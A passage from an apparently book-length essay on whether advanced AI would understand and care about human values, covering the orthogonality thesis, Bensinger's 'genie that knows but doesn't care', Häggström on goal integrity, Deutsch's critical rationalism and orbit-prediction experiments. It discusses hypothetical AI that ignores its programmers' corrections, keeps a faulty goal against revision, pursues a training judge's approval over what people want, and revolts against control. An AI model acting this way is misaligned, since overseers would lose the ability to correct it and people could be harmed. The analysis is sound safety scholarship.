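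Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about one of Yudkowsky's stories, in which an AI that has learned to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He objected that the AI could control a galaxy but could not tell a smiley from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised the objection briefly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, doubting that a system brilliant enough to rewire brains would wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding.

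### The genie knows, but doesn't care

Hibbard and Pinker assume that the machine goes wrong because it misunderstands. Rob Bensinger denied this in 2013, in reply to an earlier version of Loosemore's objection. If a genie responds to a wish by destroying the world, the wisher tends to think that the genie was too stupid to understand, too weak to deliver or simply malicious. Bensinger pointed out that it might be a genie that "knows, but doesn't care", meaning that it understood the wish perfectly and acted on a different goal.

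The demolition planner whose objective depends only on time and cost could be a genie of this kind. If somebody asks who would suffer from the collapse of the occupied block, the planner can list the eighty households and what each would lose. It can correctly add that its programmers would be horrified. But this knowledge has no bearing on its objective, because it doesn't change the time or the cost.

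Bensinger explains why programmers cannot simply tell the machine to do what people mean. They have to put the goal into an early version of the system, which is not yet clever enough to understand that instruction, so they must spell it out in terms that version can follow. If they get it slightly wrong, the system will already be acting on the faulty goal by the time it is clever enough to see the mistake. It may know that the programmers now wish they had written something else, but it has a reason to change only if its goal already includes caring about their wishes.

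Loosemore replies that such a machine would be inconsistent. He thinks that people who tell these stories assume a "doctrine of logical infallibility", on which a system that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong. Yet any very intelligent system would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors, that software updates can have unexpected effects, and that it often has to stop a search early. When the programmers protest that the drip is the result of a design error, they are describing a kind of failure that the system knows it is prone to, so if it carried on regardless, it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it was not.

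In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore adds that a machine that ignores an inconvenient truth about the drip presumably ignored others while it was learning, in which case it would never have become superintelligent. He expects that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as what he calls a swarm relaxation intelligence. Such a system weighs a great many weak constraints at once and has no single goal statement whose failure could ruin everything. He counts people as systems of this kind, with about seven billion already in existence.

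One glaring failure is weak evidence that a system is generally stupid. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, and that such errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. But Loosemore's critics have a better reply, that the nanny need not be making an error at all.

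One reader of his longer essay imagines programmers who write a formula, B001, which they hope captures benevolence, and give a machine the goal of maximising it. The machine may well realise that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, but it has no reason to switch to a better formula. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky's view in the same way, saying that the AI would listen to the protests, believe them and recognise that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it "just won't care".

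The machine's position is consistent because it can be mistaken about how to achieve its goal without being mistaken about the goal itself. It should check whether the drip will raise B001, and if the programmers find an error in its pharmacology, it should accept the correction. When they tell it that B001 was a bad choice of formula, it can agree completely and still continue to maximise B001.

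Loosemore answered that the B001 example only repeats the standard argument that his paper had already rebutted. He also said that he was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and another reader then accused him of equivocating. The exchange got little further, probably because the two sides meant different things by a goal. Bensinger and Yudkowsky mean whatever drives the system's choices. Loosemore means something more like an instruction that stays open to correction, along with "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended.

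Loosemore has a fair point about the checking code. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of its plans. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before it acts would not consult them before the rewiring. If its goal really does put asking first, it will ask. But then, as Bensinger claimed, people are safe because of what the designers put into the goal, not because the machine is intelligent. Loosemore is confident that designers could give a machine empathy, but he makes the large assumption that they "knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it".

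Sotala (2015) sided with Bensinger, but reports in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that he understood Loosemore's point only after long discussions and came to think it important. It still holds up quite well as a point about design, since nobody has to build a machine around one rigid formula, and the developers of language models do not. They also reverse the order Bensinger assumed, since a model gains a fair understanding of what people mean from text before they train it to behave in particular ways. They can even use that understanding in the training, as Anthropic did when it had a model judge its own answers against written principles. But this kind of training rewards whatever the judge approves of, which may differ from what people want, and a model could learn the difference and pursue the judge's approval.

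Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) treats genies as an engineering problem, now that people are giving AI systems access to their inboxes, bank accounts and physical infrastructure. Its proposed coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. One kind of genie takes requests so literally that someone who wants a cup of coffee may get a coffee plantation. The coefficient wouldn't show whether the system had misunderstood the request, so a tester would also have to ask it what the user wanted. If it knew that she wanted one cup and bought the plantation anyway, it would have understood her without caring, like Bensinger's genie.

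### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon make a more general objection, which applies to the argument that the paperclip story illustrates. They set out that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and people would lose control of such a system because it would have more of everything that keeps them in charge now. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If the word has two meanings,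 the conclusion does not follow, so they test the argument using each meaning in both premises.

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. A generally intelligent agent could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand could one day wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A defender of premise 2 would have to claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not bother to, would never revise a goal as a result, or would revise it and then fail to act on the new one. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, so a defender of orthogonality needs substantial new arguments.

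Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but isn't a threat, because it has no information about anything except the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a chess program that becomes dangerous after it works out that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and weaker opponents. To reach these conclusions, the program has to consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving from a narrower frame to a wider one, where a frame is the set of things that an agent treats as relevant to its problem.

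Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that could take control from humans would need the general's ability. But if it can think beyond its task far enough to consider its power supply, why wouldn't it also ask whether its goal was any good? Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a vastly improved AlphaGo is supposed to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts it is supposed never to have, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". The line between the two lists seems arbitrary to them.

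They conclude that no notion of intelligence is both general enough for premise 1 and instrumental enough for premise 2. This offers only limited reassurance, because they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

Müller and Cannon also consider a repair to the argument: a machine might see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to act differently. Immanuel Kant held that moral insight brings motivation with it, and David Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon say the repair is possible but would need a good deal of defending, and they point out that anyone who adopts it does not need the orthogonality thesis. The repair is very close to the no-concern argument, so their dilemma does not refute that argument, though it still needs support.

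### Would a paperclip maximiser change its mind?

Häggström provides some of the support. He counts all intelligence as instrumental, so he thinks the word can mean the same thing in both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would, but he doubts that reflection would lead it to a new goal.

If the paperclip maximiser considered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would result in fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal. Researchers call this tendency goal integrity and expect it in agents with almost any final goal, because an agent that abandons its goal will usually achieve less of it.

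The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not move beyond its interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its original goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He allows that a true paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a still more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed.

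Häggström's point that a Go-playing AI could consider an ethical thought and still reject it also applies to the rest of Müller and Cannon's second list. But the machine might also accept many claims that sound ethical. It could work out that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world, and it would respond "Yes, but so what".

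Häggström admits that this reasoning would fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical but does not rule them out, and he concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was a little circular, because it assumed that a machine could have a stable goal like paperclips. Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, the machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

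Häggström has the stronger argument about what is possible. Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goals could exist in principle. That includes a machine that reflects on its goal and keeps it.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples also counts against their view. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She has widened her frame, but the child's enjoyment matters to her decision because she already cares about the child. A hustler could widen his frame just as far, notice the same enjoyment and use it to get the child to bet her pocket money.

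Müller and Cannon are right, however, that the maximiser's rigidity needs explaining. Goal integrity keeps a machine's goal fixed when the machine judges everything by one standard. People have many conflicting goals, and language models may be similar, since their developers do not write a single final goal into them. A system with conflicting goals might well change them by thinking about them. But Müller and Cannon have not shown that the changes would be in our favour, and they themselves say there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as ethically the best outcome.

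Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that a system that revises its goals moves through a space of possible goals and may eventually settle on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere in that space, but if the three claims about morality are right, it could settle in only one place. There may also be a moderate number of stable goals, some much better for people than others, in which case the outcome would depend heavily on the goals developers first gave the system.

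### "Computers don't give a damn"

The paperclip maximiser example assumes that a system could understand what people value without caring about any of it. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn", which he thought explained why they failed to understand ordinary language. On his view, following a conversation or a story requires seeing what is at stake in it, and a system can't do that if nothing matters to it.

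Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsibility to the world. Someone with judgment knows that her description of a situation is distinct from the situation itself, and cares whether the description is right. A machine that only reckons might process the sentence "the block is empty" without caring whether the block is actually empty. If a light came on in a window, a person with judgment would stop the countdown, because she had been concerned all along about the people who might be inside.

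If Haugeland and Smith are right, the paperclip maximiser cannot exist as Bostrom's defenders describe it, because a machine that cared about nothing would not understand what it was destroying. This objection is about understanding, whereas Searle had argued that computers have no motives because they are not conscious.

A person who understands cruelty and is unmoved by it is a good test of whether understanding human values requires caring about them. Suppose a debt collector visits a woman who owes his employer money. He ignores the television and picks up a vase, having correctly guessed that it is the only thing she kept from her grandmother's house. He tells her to pay or he will drop it. She cannot pay, so he drops it, and her tears neither please nor trouble him.

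The collector seems to understand destruction very well. He can explain why the vase mattered, he identified it in a house that he had never visited, and he knows what she would still have if she had paid. He understands the loss better than a kind neighbour who hears the crash and offers to buy her a new vase. (Häggström's own human comparison, a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin, is less useful here, because the addict may care about her a great deal and rob her anyway.)

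One response is that the collector does not grasp that what he did was cruel, only that other people would call it cruel. Philosophers who think that moral knowledge always motivates often say this about people who seem to have the knowledge but not the motivation. The view is respectable for "cruel" and "wrong" but less convincing for "destroyed". The vase counts as destroyed because of what it was and who was worse off without it, and the collector has those facts right.

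A better reply for Haugeland's defenders is that the collector does care about many things, including his wages and his own safety. He has presumably lost something himself, which may be how he knows what to look for on a shelf. He also cares whether he is right about the vase, because a wrong guess would cost him money. So he has some of the concern for getting the world right that Smith asks for, without any concern for the woman. His case shows that one can understand another person's loss without caring about that person, but not that something that cared about nothing at all could understand it.

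It is hard to say whether the paperclip maximiser cares about anything. It checks its beliefs against the world, because false beliefs would lead it to make fewer paperclips, and it pursues its goal tirelessly. Haugeland and Smith would probably reply that this is still reckoning, because nothing is at stake for the machine itself. If so, the maximiser is an example for the no-recognition argument and not for the no-concern argument, though it is just as dangerous to people.

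The difference would matter to developers because, if a system cannot fully understand loss without coming to care about it, work on deeper understanding is also work on safety. If AI systems are more like the debt collector, developers could teach a model everything about loss and would still have to train it to avoid causing any. Records of real incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, can help by showing whether agents name a harm and cause it anyway. The human case suggests developers should not rely on understanding alone, since telling the collector more about the vase would not reform him.

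## Planetary orbits: prediction without explanation

The debt collector picked the right vase because he had worked out why it mattered to its owner. A thief with good records of which objects people plead for might pick the same vase without knowing why it mattered. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that such predictions, however accurate, never amount to an explanation. If he is right, a machine could predict to the second when a tower would collapse without understanding that anyone would lose something.

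### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch holds that knowledge consists of explanations, and that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The ancient Greeks explained winter with a story in which the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother's grief makes the earth cold. A storyteller could swap in another goddess, or replace the grief with anger, and the story would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets weaker sunlight for half the year. Its details are much harder to change, and unlike the story, it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

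The explanation of why the bombed tower counts as destroyed is also hard to vary, because it fails if we take away the eighty households.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that people cannot derive explanations directly from what they observe. Somebody who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling sees only movements. To learn to do it herself, she has to guess what each step is for. Bayesian updating, which means adjusting confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, can help her choose between guesses but cannot supply a new one. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in describing learning as guessing followed by criticism, and their followers call themselves critical rationalists.

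Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He argues in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel, that the brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, and that technology can add to both. He concludes that no machine could have ideas that were permanently beyond us. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program that creates explanations as people do, and he does not think present AI is on the way to becoming one. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of a talk he gave at Cambridge.

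His main example is chess. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead, or to invent a new game. This may be a fair history of chess programs, but it fits language models badly, since they improved as developers trained them on an ever wider range of text. His broader complaint does apply to language models, because their basic training consists of prediction from data.

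### Ten million solar systems

The history of astronomy contains a famous case of prediction without explanation. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict where a planet would be, but not say why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two bodies,

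*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law covers tides and falling apples, about which Kepler's ellipses imply nothing.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions in each as a sequence of 1,000 observations. The observations were a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. The researchers divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins so that the network could predict the next position the way a language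 model predicts the next word.

The model learned to predict planets' positions extremely accurately. On solar systems it had never seen, its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

To find out what lay behind the predictions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the model extends a small number of examples. Any few examples are compatible with endless rules, so the rule a learner settles on reveals what it was already inclined to assume, which researchers call its inductive bias. A student who knows mechanics might see ten values of some unlabelled quantity and have no idea what it measures. But if it depends only on the state of the system, she would expect two planets with the same masses, positions and velocities to have the same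 value. The test of the model went like this:

1. Choose a quantity that depends only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train the model a little further on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Record what it predicts for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 such quantities, and see which orbits the model tends to treat alike.
5. Compare these with the orbits that a reference predictor, which has access to the true state, treats alike.

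The model did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then asked for the force itself. They gave the model the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the arrows it drew for the remaining points were mostly wrong. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions in five different samples. Newton's law would have appeared as *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search returned these instead:

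| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The five are the best short formulas a search could find for predictions that follow no simple law, and a different search might have found others, so they should not be treated as the model's theories of gravity. But if the model had been using Newton's law, the search would have found the same simple formula every time.

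The model could not have worked out a planet's mass from its positions, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the extra training, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. For that model, the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), which at least gets weaker with distance but is not Newton's law.

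The reference predictor recovered Newton's law in all five samples with a surprisingly crude method. It had the true masses, positions and velocities, and for each new case it looked up the two most similar cases in its data, much like Chen and colleagues' LOOK-UP program. Deutsch would not say that it explained anything. So a system can pass the force test by sorting cases by the right variables, without any explanation of why those variables matter. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a system that sorts by the wrong variables can hardly be using the right explanation.

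Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models learn instead by studying the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves, and whose preferred moves were legal more than 99% of the time, and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept as much of the board as they needed to pick a next move. A model trained on demolition records could go wrong in the same way, because the next step, such as surveying the columns, closing the road or ordering the charges, is usually the same whether or not anybody still lives in the building. Such a model could predict every step correctly without distinguishing an occupied block from a condemned one.

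### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the orbit model's failure to the bins. Two points that are very close together in space can fall into different bins, and the network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated at the start of training. Liu and colleagues tried to read positions off the internal codes for the bins in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The fit was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A model that cannot measure distances properly is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

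They then trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that the models would learn to recover from their own errors, and varied how many past positions a model could see. A model that saw 100 positions did something like Kepler's geometry. Its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A model that saw only two positions did something like Newton's mechanics, encoding the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well.

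Some simple mathematics shows why two positions have this effect. If Δ*t* is a short interval, a planet's next position is roughly

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)(Δ*t*)²,

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration. The first two terms carry the planet onwards in a straight line at its present speed. All that remains is the acceleration, which is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees two positions must therefore compute something proportional to the force, or its predictions will be poor. A model that sees a hundred can fit a curve to them and continue it.

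This is good evidence that transformers can represent forces, but weaker evidence that they discover explanations. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, so much of the insight came from them. Models given 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen a Keplerian model. And Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the model used it on a new task. A network can represent a force without using it for such a task. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model with the mechanism would perform better in situations unlike its training, but they call this speculation.

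These results don't carry over directly to large language models, which are trained on thousands of textbooks containing Newton's law and can explain it in simple terms, whereas the orbit models were trained only on coordinates. But a language model that can explain the law may not use it when nobody mentions it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three leading models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor.

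All three models could certainly have stated Newton's law, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied. But the test was small, the models had to produce hundreds of numbers at once, and they are now more than a year old. The test is therefore more useful as a design for further tests than as evidence about language models in general.

### Foreseeing a collapse

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt has proposed a criterion of understanding that requires more than accurate numbers. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it using a theory that is intelligible to them, and if the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to them if they can see some of its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the kinetic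 theory of gases can think of a gas as a collection of moving molecules. She can see, without calculating any pressures, that heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

A physicist can work out how orbits would differ if the sun were heavier. A planet at the same distance would have to move faster to stay in a circular orbit, because the sun would pull on it more strongly. The orbit model built by Vafa and colleagues could predict the planet's next hundred positions, but it had no theory that would lead to this conclusion.

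Suppose a monitoring system reads the strain gauges in the occupied tower block and correctly predicts that it will fall in six hours. If the system has learned only from strain gauges, it could not explain why the fall would be a loss. It would need the explanatory context, which plays the part of de Regt's theory in the case of destruction. Roughly, people lose when a thing they depend on stops functioning and they cannot easily replace it. A housing officer who grasps this can draw conclusions without calculating anything. The collapse will be worse in January than in June, and less bad if the council has already found the families other flats. A landlord who lives abroad will lose rent but not a home. If the only register of who owns the flats is in the basement, some people may also lose their claim to compensation.

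(De Regt wrote about scientists and their theories, and a housing officer's grasp of loss is not a scientific theory, so the fit is only approximate.)

A current language model can produce conclusions like these fluently, even for buildings that nobody has written about. De Regt's criterion concerns skill, so it gives some reason to credit the model with understanding. A system that combined strain gauges with a language model could predict the collapse and explain the loss, but the residents are safer only if the explanation affects what the system does. To check whether it does, a tester could adapt the test that Vafa and colleagues gave to the three language models. The tester would give an agent a list of past demolitions, some with an unlabelled score reflecting how much people lost, and ask it to fill in the missing scores. If its answers followed the height of the building or the tonnage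 of rubble, it would not be using the explanation that it can recite.

### Proofs and explanations

Results from 2026 make it hard to defend the claim that language models only remix what people have already written, which Deutsch's followers often give as the reason these models cannot originate explanations. In September, the research institute Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's long list. In October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If nobody had solved a problem before, the model cannot have copied the solution. It may have combined known techniques in a new way, but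 many human mathematicians do that too.

It is less clear whether these results are explanations, because a proof can show that something is true without showing why. For example, the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers, *n*(*n* + 1)/2, can be proved in two ways, and Lean would accept both. One way is to check that the formula works for 1 and then show that, if it works for one number, it also works for the next. This gives little idea of where the formula comes from. The other way is to write the numbers from 1 to *n* in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so the two rows together come to *n*(*n* + 1), and one row is half of that. Most people find that this second proof shows them why the formula is true.

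A count of verified proofs therefore cannot show whether they contain explanatory ideas. Some of the 722 manuscripts may well contain such ideas, and mathematicians will find out by reading them and trying the methods on other problems.

Producing a scientific theory is further still from what these models have done. The statement of a theorem fixes in advance what will count as success, but Charles Darwin had no such statement to prove. He had to notice that the variety of finches and fossils was a problem, and then guess at an answer whose form nobody had specified. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay, Deutsch claims that nobody can specify this ability in the way that programmers specify everything else a program does. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". By that standard, Astra did only part of the work on the Erdős problems,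 because Erdős had chosen them.

The best candidate for an explanatory theory comes from biology. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's claim about its own model. An account of what an unfamiliar enzyme system does, and how, would be an explanation in Deutsch's sense. But the same month *The New York Times* ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings already contained the main idea, Claude may have done little more than restate it. But if they were only puzzling measurements, Claude may have supplied the guess that made sense of them, which Deutsch thinks such programs cannot do. The case supports neither side until someone compares what the group had written down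 beforehand with what Claude added.

### The critical rationalists' dilemma

Critical rationalists have drawn a reassuring conclusion about AI risk from Deutsch's account. Eli disagrees with their argument in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, but first sets it out roughly as follows.

1. A program either can create new explanations or it cannot.
2. If it cannot, it applies set methods to a set problem. It may do some harm, but it will not be a creative, strategic adversary.
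3. If it can, it is a person. Its goals are ideas like its other ideas, so it can criticise and improve them, and we can reason with it.
4. So nobody need expect the machine of the paperclip story, which is endlessly inventive about means and never reconsiders its end.

Müller and Cannon reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". The critical rationalists' version has the advantage of a definite dividing line, but only if people can tell which side of it a program is on.

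One of Deutsch's own examples is a problem for step 2. He tells Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees it has never seen before and has to devise ways around them. He thinks it does this without creativity, because its genes contain a very sophisticated program that turns new surroundings into suitable behaviour. But to the rabbit, the wolf is still a strategic adversary. To catch the rabbit, the wolf needs a plan that works, and it can have one without being able to explain anything.

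Deutsch could fairly reply that people, unlike rabbits, can work out how wolves hunt and build a fence that wolves will never figure out. He gives a more general version of this argument in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker hosted. If someone in 1900 had built a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, but had made it incapable of thinking about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. No one can say in advance which ideas a problem will require, so a machine confined to a fixed range of ideas will eventually meet a problem it can't solve.

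This is a good reason to expect people to win a long contest with an uncreative machine, but a weaker reason to expect them to win a short one. The bomber did not need to invent explosives or discover how columns fail, because other people had already published what he needed. A machine that could combine the contents of a large library into workable plans could do a great deal of damage before it reached a problem that required a new idea. Its victims would also need time to explain what was happening to them.

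Mathematical results from 2026 add to the difficulty, because GPT-6 Astra solved some open problems that creative people had tried and failed to solve. If that took creativity, then by Deutsch's reasoning Astra is a person, which he would presumably deny. If it did not, then uncreative machines can overcome some obstacles that defeat creative people, and step 2 offers much less protection than it seemed to. A critical rationalist could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas people under attack change theirs. That is true, and it makes records of how agents behave against real defences more relevant than mathematical results.

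### Reasoning with an artificial person

According to step 3, a program that could create explanations would be open to argument about its goals. Pinker challenged this in the same conversation. He accepted that a creative machine might need freedom to consider any idea, but asked why it would need freedom to choose any goal. Deutsch answered that a machine looking for new sources of electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. To choose well, he argued, it would need values, and it would get stuck if it could not change them. Deutsch seems right about the values that guide a search, such as a preference for cheap fuels or well-understood machinery, but his example does not show that the machine would ever have to question whether electricity was worth generating.

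Eli agrees that an AGI would criticise its goals and change some of them, but argues that it could do so only in terms of other goals. A student who wonders whether to become a doctor might ask if he would be happy, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his father. Each question appeals to something he already cares about. If a friend tells him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, he will ignore the argument, even though it is valid. If he keeps questioning the goals behind his other goals, he must eventually reach some that he holds for their own sake, or a circle of goals that support one another.

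Häggström made a similar point about a machine with a single goal, but Eli's argument also applies to one with many. Evolution gave people empathy, a sense of fairness, a dislike of pain and a desire for company, and moral arguments work on us because they appeal to feelings like these. A mind that started with different inclinations might criticise its goals as freely as we do and settle on some that we would find appalling. Eli also argues from Deutsch's own idea of universality. If a computer can run any possible program, it is hard to see why it could not run a paperclip maximiser.

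This argument depends on how far an AGI's starting inclinations would differ from ours, and Eli admits having "close to no idea" what they would be. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so an AGI developed from one might begin with something like our sense of fairness, or with only our way of talking about it.

Deutsch also replies that a mind with one obsessive aim would be bad at dealing with the unexpected. He believes that prehistoric societies trained their children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anybody invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that forcing creativity to serve one aim led to stagnation, not to a planet of paperclips. But by his own account, those societies suppressed new ideas of every kind. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to suppress new ideas about making paperclips or dealing with people who tried to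 stop it.

Even if step 3 is true, we would not necessarily be safe. Deutsch says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He regards making them work for us as slavery, and told Walker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to bring about a catastrophe. He proposes giving them rights and bringing them up as members of an open society. He says this works very well with children, of whom at most about one in 100 million becomes a serious danger to civilisation.

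That figure is only a guess about children who have human instincts and were raised by human parents. It may be a poor guide to the first artificial person. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one program, so a single bad upbringing could produce thousands of dangerous copies. Deutsch notes that an AGI would have to share its hardware with any copy it made of itself, but a company that wanted more workers could buy more hardware.

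The critical rationalists concede, in Eli's summary, that an AGI might get stuck on a bad idea for a while and do a lot of damage before correcting itself. The bomber was also a universal explainer, and one of the eighty households might have talked him out of his plan, but none of them knew about it.

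## The robot and the vase: defining damage mathematically

Persuading an AI system to abandon a destructive plan works only if the system can follow the argument. A designer who doubts that it can might instead subtract points from its score whenever it does damage, using a formula that applies even if the system has no concept of damage. Computer scientists have proposed several such formulas since 2016 and tested most of them on robots in very simple simulated rooms.

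*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more points, called reward. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer.

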